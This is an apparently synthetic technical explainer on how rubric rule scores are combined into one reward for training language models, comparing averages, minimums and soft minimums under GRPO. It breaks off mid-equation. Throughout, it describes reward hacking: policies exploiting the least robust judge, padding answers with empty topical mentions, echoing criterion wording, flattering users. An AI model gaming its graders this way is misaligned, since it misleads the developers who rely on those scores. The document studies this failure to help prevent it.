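# Minimum and soft-minimum aggregation of rule scores, and exploitation of the weakest rule model

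## How several rule scores become one reward

Developers who train a language model to follow several rules usually score its answers on each rule separately. The training algorithm uses one reward per answer, so they have to combine the scores, and most take the average. Minimum aggregation uses the lowest score instead. A soft minimum is a smooth function of the scores that lies between the minimum and the average, and a setting called the temperature moves it closer to one or the other.

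The argument for using the minimum is that an average lets high scores on some rules offset a low score on another. Developers of a medical chatbot, for example, don't want courtesy to make up for dangerous advice. But the scores come from models that make mistakes, and a reward that depends on one score at a time may mostly train the language model to find the mistakes of the model producing that score.

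DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) and OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) are early examples of scoring by rule. Since 2025 the practice has spread under the name "rubric rewards", where a rubric is a checklist of criteria for grading an answer. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* traces it to the gradual refinement of grading prompts, from one general question about quality to a list of separate ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria somewhere in training or data preparation, though often only in part.

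### Rule models and their scores

The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *rule model* is anything that scores the policy's answers on one rule. Often it is a prompted judge, an existing language model that is given the question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. Some researchers instead train a scorer for the purpose. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a large model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, one of which forbids stereotyping by race, gender or sexual orientation. They then trained a smaller model with ten outputs, one per rule, to reproduce the ratings.

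The number that a rule model gives to one response on one rule is a *rule score*, and it comes in three forms. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use all of them:

- A pass/fail verdict is 1 or 0, depending on whether the judge writes "Yes" or "No".
- A logit is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to "No". Zero means an even split, and there is no upper or lower limit.
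- A probability is the logit squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

If a judge puts 90 percent on "Yes" and 10 percent on "No", the logit is about 2.2, the probability is 0.9 and the verdict is a pass. The three forms diverge when the judge is nearly certain. Raising "Yes" from 99.9 to 99.99999 percent doesn't change the verdict and barely changes the probability, but it raises the logit from 6.9 to 16.1. Logits of that size are ordinary. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that with Mistral-7B as the judge, logits for met and unmet criteria were about 22 apart on average.

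How developers extract the score also affects how often it is right. Xie and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against reference labels from GPT-4o. Its written verdicts were 52 percent accurate, with each criterion counted by its weight. Thresholding its logits gave 77 percent, and a linear classifier on its internal activations gave 88. So two rule models built on the same network for the same rule can differ greatly in quality.

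### The training loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out what has become the standard recipe. They applied it to medical and scientific questions, where no program can check an answer automatically. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy, in their case Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against that prompt's own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.
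3. A formula combines the scores of each answer into one number, the *aggregate reward*.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a high reward become more likely and answers with a low reward less likely.

The loop then repeats with the updated policy. Aggregation is the third step, and anything the formula discards there never reaches the policy.

For the fourth step most of this work uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares the answers in a group with one another and gives each answer $i$ an advantage

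$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the aggregate reward of that answer, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Doubling all four rewards, or adding ten to each, would change nothing. What matters about an aggregation formula under GRPO is therefore the order in which it puts the answers of a group and the relative distances between them. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a problem that *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, handles by discarding such groups and sampling more prompts. The opposite case deserves some care too: where the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the division by a small standard deviation blows up whatever small differences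 remain, including differences that are only noise in a rule score.

Many recipes train the policy to maximize the expected reward minus a *KL penalty*. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities that the policy gives to text differ from those of the starting model. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the same divergence more heavily; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty helps limit over-optimization, since a learned scorer tends to be least reliable on text unlike its training data. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. But its reward came from checking the final answer to a math problem, which gives a policy much less opportunity for exploitation than a judge's score does.

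The brake is meant to limit *reward hacking*, which is raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Familiar cases are answers that grow longer without getting better and answers that flatter the user. With rubrics, a policy may also repeat the wording of a criterion, for instance by declaring that it has ensured safety.

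We have reason to expect some reward hacking whatever formula combines the scores. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a measured reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, when every possible randomized policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, a case of no practical use. The theorem doesn't cover how easily a particular training run will find a hack, which the choice of formula can affect.

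### The weighted average and compensation

The usual way to combine the scores is the normalized weighted average. With $K$ rules, a score $s_k$ on rule $k$ and a weight $w_k$ for its importance, the aggregate reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues use this formula with pass/fail scores and four fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics, though under GRPO the division cancels out because all answers in a group share one rubric. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This variant did best. On HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations, its relative gain over a judge that scored answers without a rubric was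 up to 31 percent. But the judge combines the rules internally, so nobody can tell how much each one counted.

The formula has a fixed exchange rate. A loss of one point on rule $i$ costs exactly as much as a gain of $w_i/w_j$ points on rule $j$ brings in, however low the score on rule $i$ already is. Making up for a low score on one rule with high scores on others is *compensation*, or trading a rule away. Suppose a user asks what to mix to get a stained bath clean in a hurry. One answer recommends bleach together with an acidic descaler, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas, and does so warmly and in full detail. The other warns against mixing products and names a single safe one, in two curt lines. Three rule models with equal weights might score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

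| Answer | Safety | Politeness | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, detailed, dangerous | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Curt, brief, safe | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The dangerous answer gets the highest reward, so GRPO would make similar answers more likely. This can happen even if every score in the table is accurate, because the fault is in the formula that combines them.

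Giving safety a weight slightly above 1.1 is enough to reverse the order here, but the weight needed depends on how many other rules there are. With eight more easy rules on which the dangerous answer leads by 0.45 each, safety needs a weight above 5.6. Rubrics of 7 to 20 items are long enough for this to happen. Pass/fail scores do not solve the problem either. With the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, an answer that misses one essential criterion but meets an important one and an optional one (0.7 + 0.3) earns the same as an answer that meets the essential one but misses the other two. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that different patterns of passes and failures can produce the same reward.

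Compensation matters because training encourages policies to exploit it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which also measured the damage in medical training, explains why. A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed weight regardless of how hard it is to meet. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may add no more to the reward than a reminder to drink water, yet it takes clinical reasoning that the policy often lacks, while the reminder takes almost no effort. A policy trained to raise the expected reward will therefore learn to add the reminders first.

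The weights also do not fully determine how much each rule influences the average. Fan and colleagues show that a rule's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between its typical score on answers that meet the rule and on answers that do not. A rule whose logits differ by 30 between good and bad answers therefore counts three times as much as an equally weighted rule whose logits differ by 10, without anyone having chosen this.

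Even so, the weighted average remains the default. Shan and Shao compare nine ways of turning criteria into a reward, none of which is the minimum. The closest one multiplies the probabilities that each step of a solution is correct. Some designers modify the average where letting high scores offset low ones would do the most harm. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to use tools safely, averages scores over several dimensions of behavior. When an answer breaks a strict criterion within a dimension, a penalty replaces that dimension's whole score, though the other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

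### Two meanings of "weakest"

Replacing the average with the minimum ties the reward to the weakest rule, but "weakest rule" is ambiguous. It can mean the rule with the lowest score on a given response, called the *binding rule* because it alone sets the minimum. The binding rule varies between responses. In the table, it is safety for the dangerous response and completeness for the safe one.

The phrase can also refer to the *least robust rule model*, the one that a policy can exploit most easily. This is a property of the rule model, not of any one answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on the same medical answers and criteria. GPT-5 passed a criterion that the majority rejected in 4.4 percent of its judgments, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 37.1 percent. Error rates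 on ordinary answers are only a rough guide to how easily a policy trained against a judge can exploit it. Still, when the researchers trained a policy on GPT-4o-mini, which had an error rate of 10.3 percent on medical answers by the same measure, the reward from that judge rose steeply while scores from the stronger models improved much less. Using a single judge for all rules doesn't remove the problem, since the same judge may verify a word limit well and a claim about drug interactions badly.

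The two can differ. Suppose that in the bath example the safety model is hard to fool, while the completeness model gives credit for any mention of a topic. For the dangerous answer, fooling the completeness model would raise an average but leave the minimum at 0.10. For the safe answer, completeness has the lowest score, so adding a few empty sentences that mention the right topics would raise the minimum from 0.40 to as much as 0.60.

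Whether the minimum is a good replacement for the average depends on whether it stops high scores on some rules from making up for low scores on others, and whether it pushes the policy to exploit the least robust rule model. The second effect depends largely on how often that model gives the lowest score during training.

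## What the minimum rewards and what it ignores

Minimum aggregation gives a response $y$ the aggregate reward

$$R(y) = \min_i s_i(y),$$

where $s_i(y)$ is the score on rule $i$. Scores above the lowest have no effect, so nothing can compensate for a low one. Economists call the formula the Leontief function, after a model of production in which a factory needs its inputs in fixed proportions and extra wheels are useless without extra car bodies.

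*On non-Pareto efficiency* (Kaliszewski, 2024) applies the minimum to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines each country's scores for life expectancy, education and income with a geometric mean. Switzerland leads the index with 0.98, 0.92 and 0.98, and Iceland comes third with about 0.96 on all three. If the minimum replaces the geometric mean, Iceland leads, Switzerland drops to eighth, and Hong Kong falls from fourth to fourteenth because of its education score. But the minimum favors balance only when balance raises the lowest score. A response with 0.5 on every rule loses to one with 0.55, 0.9 and 0.9.

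### Four responses under both formulas

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and three rule models score them as follows (the numbers are invented). The advantages come from the GRPO formula.

| Response | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Average | Advantage (average) | Minimum | Advantage (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 0.2 | −1.52 |
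| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −1.18 | 0.6 | +1.18 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.51 | 0.5 | +0.51 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | +1.52 | 0.4 | −0.17 |

The four averages have a mean of 0.658 and a standard deviation of 0.049, so D's advantage is (0.733 − 0.658)/0.049, or about 1.52. The four minimums have a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.148, so B's advantage is (0.6 − 0.425)/0.148, or about 1.18. The average ranks the responses D, A, C, B, while the minimum ranks them B, C, D, A, and every advantage changes sign. Training on the average makes responses like D more likely and responses like B less likely. Training on the minimum makes responses like B and C more likely and discourages responses like A the most.

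Whether B should win depends on what the scores mean. If rule 3 is about safety and 0.2 means that A is probably dangerous, the designer wanted A to rank low. But the minimum also ranks B, which is mediocre on everything, above D, which is excellent on two rules and weak on rule 1. If rule 1 is about tone, that looks like a mistake.

Giving important rules larger weights doesn't fix this. Multiplying a rule's score by a larger weight makes that score less likely to be the lowest, so the rule loses influence under the minimum, whereas it would gain influence under an average.

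### Where the concentrated gradient comes from

If every rule score were a differentiable function of the policy's parameters, the gradient of the minimum would be the gradient of the binding rule's score, and the other rules would contribute nothing. With an average of three rules, each rule's gradient would have a weight of one third. At a tie, like the one between rules 2 and 3 in response C, the gradient of the minimum is not unique. Any weighted average of the two rules' gradients is a valid subgradient (strictly a supergradient, because the minimum is concave), and the software has to use one of them.

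Policy-gradient training doesn't differentiate the rule models at all. A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so no derivative passes from a rule score through the text back to the policy. Training relies on this identity instead:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $b$ is a baseline such as the group's mean reward. The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the policy's probabilities, so the rule models only need to supply scores, which human raters could also do.

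GRPO replaces $R(y)-b$ with the advantage and applies it to every token of the response. A's advantage of −1.52 therefore lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the ones that earned 0.9 on rules 1 and 2. Because nothing in the update identifies rule 3 as the problem, the policy learns about it only over many groups, as features that accompany higher minimums become more common.

The intuition holds when the same rule has the lowest score in every response of a group. The minimum then equals that rule's score, so the update is the same as training on that rule alone. When the lowest-scoring rule differs between responses, the update compares scores from different rule models. D gets a better advantage than A because its 0.4 on rule 1 exceeds A's 0.2 on rule 3, even though A scores half a point higher than D on rule 1. This comparison makes sense only if the two rule models use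 the same scale.

### What the policy gets no credit for

Raising a score that is not the lowest does not change the reward. For example, raising C's score on rule 1 from 0.9 to 1.0 leaves its reward at 0.5. D's scores on rules 2 and 3 could also both fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without reducing its reward. Scores above the lowest stay high only if something else preserves them, such as a KL penalty or other responses in which those rules have the lowest score.

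Specialists in multi-criteria optimization have a standard repair, which Kaliszewski calls the generalized Leontief function. It adds a small multiple $\rho$ of the sum of all scores:

$$R(y) = \min_i s_i(y) + \rho \sum_i s_i(y).$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, D gets 0.62 and its degraded version gets 0.52, while the order B, C, D, A stays the same. However, gains on other rules can again compensate for a loss on the binding rule, though they must be much larger than the loss. Offsetting a loss of 0.05 takes gains totaling 0.55.

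Ties are a more serious problem with pass/fail scores. The minimum is then 1 if the response meets every rule and 0 otherwise, so a response that fails one rule out of ten gets the same reward as one that fails all ten. Suppose a response meets each of ten rules with probability 0.8, independently. It succeeds on all ten about 11 percent of the time, and a group of 16 responses contains no success about 16 percent of the time. If the probability per rule drops to 0.7, the share of groups without a success rises to about 63 percent. Every response in such a group has the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it.

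A single rule beyond the policy's present ability has the same effect. Under a weighted average, a rule that every response fails adds the same constant to every reward and cancels out of the advantages, so the policy can still learn from the other rules. Under the minimum, the failed rule sets all the rewards to zero. For example, the rubric for a medical prompt might require an obscure drug interaction that no response mentions. If half of the responses advise calling an ambulance and half don't, they all still get zero, and the policy doesn't learn to give that advice. Graded scores help somewhat, because the responses' lowest scores will usually differ a little. But if those differences are mostly noise, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns them into full-sized advantages.

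The binding rule also changes during training. Suppose that lengthening answers raises completeness and lowers concision, so that completeness scores $\theta$ and concision scores $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ measures length. The minimum is highest at $\theta = 0.5$. With direct differentiation, the slope is +1 below that point and −1 above it, so an optimizer taking steps of 0.1 would jump from 0.46 to 0.56 and back indefinitely. Sampling softens the jump. If responses are spread evenly between $\theta - 0.1$ and $\theta + 0.1$, then at $\theta = 0.46$ completeness binds in 70 percent of them and concision in 30 percent. The expected slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as $\theta$ approaches 0.5. Sampling does not prevent slower drift, in which one rule goes unrewarded while another binds, and its score falls until it becomes the lowest and the policy has to relearn it.

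### Choosing which rules to emphasize

These costs turn out to be large in at least one experiment. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, trained six policies at the company Scale AI, three on questions about images and three on the medical conversations of HealthBench. One of their baselines was an all-or-nothing reward, which for pass/fail scores is the minimum. On all six policies it left the average rubric score within 0.2 points of the untrained model's. It didn't even raise the quantity it directly rewards, the share of responses that meet every required criterion. For the image questions, those shares were (in percent):

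| Policy | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Weighted sum | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 22.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

So the weighted sum, which allows compensation, produced more fully compliant responses than the reward that does not. On HealthBench, the share of fully compliant responses was between 2 and 6 percent under every reward, and the differences were too small to mean much. The likely explanation is that too few groups contained both successes and failures. The training settings may also have contributed, because a low learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.1 kept every policy near its starting point, which most disadvantages a reward that seldom gives any signal.

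POW3R, the researchers' own method in the last column, is based on the observation that a criterion can teach the policy something only if some responses in the group meet it and others don't. Before training, roughly half of the criteria didn't meet this condition. Depending on the policy and dataset, 17 to 26 percent were met by every response and 20 to 33 percent were met by none. The importance weights that people had assigned were almost uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied.

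After each pass through the training data, POW3R computes the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts on each criterion and compares it with the average for criteria of the same category. It raises the weights of criteria on which responses differ and lowers the others. The weights change gradually and stay between 0.67 and 1.5 times their original values. Each category, such as truthfulness or style, keeps its share of the total weight. On Qwen3-VL-4B, POW3R raised the average rubric score to 48.8, compared with 47.1 for the fixed weighted sum, and reached given scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In a later comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with ordinary rubric rewards but 0.8 points lower than their own method.

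Focal Reward also changes the weights during training, but it favors criteria with low scores. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, have a judge compare the responses in a group two at a time and score them on each criterion, from 0 to 10. The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. It ranks the responses using the original weights.
2. It computes each criterion's average score in the group, counting the better responses more heavily, and divides by 10 to get a saturation $P$ between 0 and 1.
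3. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$, rescales the weights to their original total and ranks the responses again.

A criterion on which good responses average 3 out of 10 gets a factor of 0.49, and one on which they average 9 gets 0.01. That is a ratio of 49 to 1, while POW3R's limits allow at most about 2.2 to 1. One example prompt asked for first-person role play. With fixed weights, a fluent, detailed response ranked highly even though it ignored this requirement. Focal Reward put more weight on the requirement and gave a higher score to a response that followed it.

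Across six benchmarks and three policies, Focal Reward beat the best fixed weighting by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on initially hard criteria was 47.4 percent, compared with 39.2 percent with fixed weights, while the pass rate on easy ones barely changed. Continual updating seems to matter most. When the researchers computed the weights once and then froze them, the average on the general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with uniform weights.

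When no response meets a criterion, POW3R lowers that criterion's weight and Focal Reward raises it. With pass/fail verdicts, the extra weight has little use, because a criterion that every response fails cannot separate one response from another. With scores from 0 to 10, the extra weight can help, since a response that scores 3 is better than one that scores 1 and the policy can learn from the difference. It can also do harm if the judge is wrong about that criterion, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reweighting may amplify a judge's systematic errors.

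Minimum aggregation resembles an extreme version of Focal Reward, with all the weight on the lowest score. However, Focal Reward applies one set of weights to the whole group, whereas the minimum can use a different rule for each response. Huang and colleagues included a baseline called Min-Score, which builds its weights around the criterion with the lowest score. It improved on the untrained models but trailed fixed weighting on all three policies. For Qwen2.5-7B, Min-Score raised the benchmark average from 33.8 to 40.6, while uniform weights reached 43.5. Models learned from Min-Score but not from the all-or-nothing reward of Tyagi and colleagues. This is consistent with the idea that graded scores reduce the problem of ties, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

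### The average of minimums and the minimum of averages

Training with minimum aggregation takes the lowest rule score of each response and maximizes the average of these scores over responses, $\mathbb{E}[\min_i s_i(y)]$. A different objective averages each rule's score over all responses and maximizes the lowest of these averages, $\min_i \mathbb{E}[s_i(y)]$.

Suppose a policy writes one of two responses with equal probability, and their scores on two rules are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each response has a minimum score of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. Each rule has an average score of 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. The average of the minimums is never higher than the minimum of the averages, because a response's minimum score is at most its score on any given rule.

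The choice of objective can change which policy wins. A policy that always writes a response with scores (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.4 on both objectives, so it beats the coin-flipping policy on the average of minimums but loses to it on the minimum of averages. The average of minimums is usually the better fit for a safety rule, because a user who gets a dangerous answer isn't helped by the safe but useless answer that someone else gets. The minimum of averages lets one response make up for another in this way. It makes more sense when people care about the averages, for instance when a developer wants a model to be acceptable on its worst type of task.

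In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no single reward function can rank all policies by the minimum of several expected rewards, unless one of them is never above the others under any policy, so the others never matter. More generally, they show that a single reward function can reproduce the ranking given by a rule for combining expected rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. They note the parallel with a theorem of Harsanyi (1955) in social choice theory, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

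The coin flip shows why. Whatever reward $r$ a designer assigns to the two responses, the expected reward of the coin-flipping policy is halfway between the rewards of always writing the first and always writing the second, so it can't be higher than both. But the minimum of averages is 0 for each of those two policies and 0.5 for the coin-flipping policy.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly because training in complex environments rarely reaches the best policy. If the reward only had to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist. Their theorem doesn't count against minimum aggregation, since the lowest rule score of a response is an ordinary reward. The theorem covers only objectives that are determined by each rule's average score, which the average minimum is not. The coin-flipping policy has the same averages as a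 policy that always scores (0.5, 0.5), but its average minimum is 0 and the other policy's is 0.5.

### Optimizing the minimum of averages

A designer can still optimize the minimum of averages by letting the reward change during training. Write $J_i$ for the policy's average score on rule $i$. The lowest average equals the lowest weighted average that any choice of nonnegative weights summing to one can produce:

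$$\min_i J_i = \min_{w} \sum_i w_i J_i.$$

Training becomes a game in which two sides take turns: an adversary picks the weights that give the policy the lowest reward, and the policy maximizes its reward under those weights. A common update for the adversary multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta J_i}$, where $J_i$ is the policy's average score on rule $i$ and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two rules start with equal weights and have average scores of 0.8 and 0.5, a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.43 and 0.57. The policy then trains for a while on the weighted average with the new weights.

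The game can be unstable. In the coin-flip example, a weight slightly above one half on rule 1 makes it best always to write the first response. Rule 2's average then falls to zero and the adversary shifts weight to rule 2, which makes the second response best. At exactly equal weights, every mixture of the two responses earns the same reward, so training doesn't keep the policy at the even split. Small steps or averaging over time can keep the policy and the adversary from cycling. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), which uses alternating updates to improve a model's worst task, warns that a single task can dominate training under the strict version. The approach also applies outside language models. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the adversary picks the worst reward for the current policy in simulations of traffic and a pandemic. That method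 is guaranteed to converge to an approximate stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use a softer adversary to train a chatbot on objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps a probability distribution over weights and shifts it toward the weights under which the policy does worst. They argue that a single worst-case choice of weights would reward improvement only at that point and would jump around as the worst case changed. They also base the adversary's choice of weights on how each response ranks within its batch, so that a reward model with large scores doesn't dominate.

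MAESTRO aims for a model that serves every stated preference well, including the one it handles worst. The prompt states the weights ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and the policy can adapt to them, so MAESTRO does not optimize exactly the minimum of averages. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its weighted reward at the worst-served preference was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. On a summarization task with two objectives that hardly conflict, three of the four competing methods did better than MAESTRO by this measure.

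## The soft minimum and its temperature

The strict minimum ignores every score above the lowest, and with pass/fail scores it often gives every response in a group the same reward. A soft minimum puts extra weight on the lowest score but keeps some on the others. Several formulas are called soft minimums, and one popular one can lower the reward when a response gets better.

### The log-mean-exp formula

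For $m$ rules with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and a temperature $\tau > 0$, the best-behaved version is

$$R(y) = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-s_i/\tau}\right).$$

The exponential turns low scores into large numbers, which dominate the average inside the brackets. The logarithm and the factor $-\tau$ then convert the result back to the scale of the scores. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this function under the name "mellowmax" as a way to combine the estimated values of an agent's possible actions. They show that its limits are the average and the minimum or maximum. Here, a very large $\tau$ gives the average and a $\tau$ near zero gives the minimum.

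The distance from the minimum is easier to see after factoring out the lowest score, $s_{\min}$:

$$R(y) = s_{\min} - \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-(s_i - s_{\min})/\tau}\right).$$

No term in this sum exceeds 1, and the term for the lowest rule equals 1, so the sum lies between 1 and $m$. The reward is therefore never below the minimum and at most $\tau \log m$ above it. (Code should use this second form as well, since $e^{-s_i/\tau}$ can overflow at low temperatures.)

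Differentiating the reward with respect to $s_i$ gives the weight of rule $i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Take a response with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2:

| Temperature | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.8 | Weight on 0.7 | Weight on 0.2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
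| 1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Near zero (minimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

For scores between 0 and 1, the soft minimum at a temperature of 1 is close to an average. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the lowest score, although the reward is 0.14 above that score.

Lowering the temperature can change which response wins. These are the four responses from the comparison of the average and the minimum, now with the log-mean-exp in between:

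| Response | Scores | Average | τ = 1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.4 |

At $\tau = 0.3$, response A, which has the very low score, has dropped to last place, while D still leads. This order is reasonable if a score of 0.2 means danger and 0.4 means only an awkward tone. B overtakes D at a temperature of about 0.22, and by 0.1 the order is the same as under the strict minimum.

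### Ties and importance weights

The log-mean-exp also separates responses that the strict minimum treats as equal. With ten pass/fail rules at $\tau = 0.3$, a response that meets all of them gets 1, one failure gives 0.61, two give 0.44, nine give 0.03 and ten give 0. Every failure lowers the score, though the first lowers it by 0.39 and the tenth by only 0.03. If every response in a group fails the same impossible rule, the policy can still learn from the other rules.

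Under GRPO, the soft minimum can train the policy to reduce the number of rules tied for the lowest score, even at very low temperatures. When $k$ of the $m$ rules tie for the lowest score and the rest are well above it, the reward is close to $s_{\min} + \tau \log(m/k)$. The second term shrinks with $\tau$, but if all responses in a group have the same $s_{\min}$, GRPO divides the remaining reward differences by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor of $\tau$. The strict minimum would give all these responses the same reward and therefore no training signal.

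Importance weights, which backfire under the strict minimum, can work here. The designer replaces the factor $1/m$ with a weight $p_i$ for each rule, where the weights sum to one:

$$R(y) = -\tau \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-s_i/\tau}.$$

Doubling one rule's weight relative to the others makes that rule count for more, as intended. It has the same effect on the ranking of responses as lowering the rule's score by $\tau \log 2$, or about 0.07 at $\tau = 0.1$. The effect disappears as the temperature approaches zero, where the sizes of the positive weights no longer matter.

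### The price of trading a rule away

Dividing the weights of two rules gives their exchange rate. If the lowest rule loses a small amount, another rule that scores $g$ higher must gain

$$\frac{w_{\text{low}}}{w_{\text{high}}} = e^{g/\tau}$$

times as much to keep the reward constant. For a gap of 0.5, the factor is 1.6 at $\tau = 1$, 5.3 at $\tau = 0.3$ and 148 at $\tau = 0.1$. An equally weighted average has a factor of 1 at every gap. The size of the gap in units of $\tau$ is all that counts, so a temperature means little without knowing the scale of the scores. A value of 0.3 is moderate for probabilities and practically a strict minimum for logits that differ by 20.

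The higher score loses weight as it rises, so each further gain in it offsets a smaller loss in the lower score. Suppose the policy improves the example response until the scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all reach 1.0. Under the average, this total gain of 0.6 would offset a loss of 0.6 on the remaining rule, three times its score of 0.2. Under the log-mean-exp with $\tau = 0.3$, it offsets a drop from 0.20 to 0.14. With $\tau = 0.1$, it offsets a drop of less than 0.001.

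At $\tau = 1$, however, the policy can still gain by scoring 0 on the weakest rule. A response with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.64, more than the original response's 0.61.

For unbounded scores such as logits, no gain on the other rules, however large, can make up for a loss on the lowest rule greater than $\tau \log(1/w_{\text{low}})$, which is 0.11 for the example response at $\tau = 0.3$. The soft minimum thus limits total compensation, and offsetting even a small loss on the lowest rule takes a larger gain on the others. No weighted average with fixed weights has both properties.

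### When better compliance lowers the reward

Many people would write down a different formula first. It uses the same weights $w_i$ to average the scores:

$$S(y) = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-s_i/\tau}.$$

This softmax-weighted average has the same two limits as the log-mean-exp but approaches the minimum faster. On the example response, it gives 0.57, 0.37 and 0.21 at temperatures of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports the same difference in speed for the corresponding versions that approximate a maximum.

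The trouble is that the weights depend on the scores. Raising a score increases its own contribution but also shifts weight away from it and toward the lower ones. Differentiating both effects gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = w_i\left[1 - \frac{s_i - S}{\tau}\right].$$

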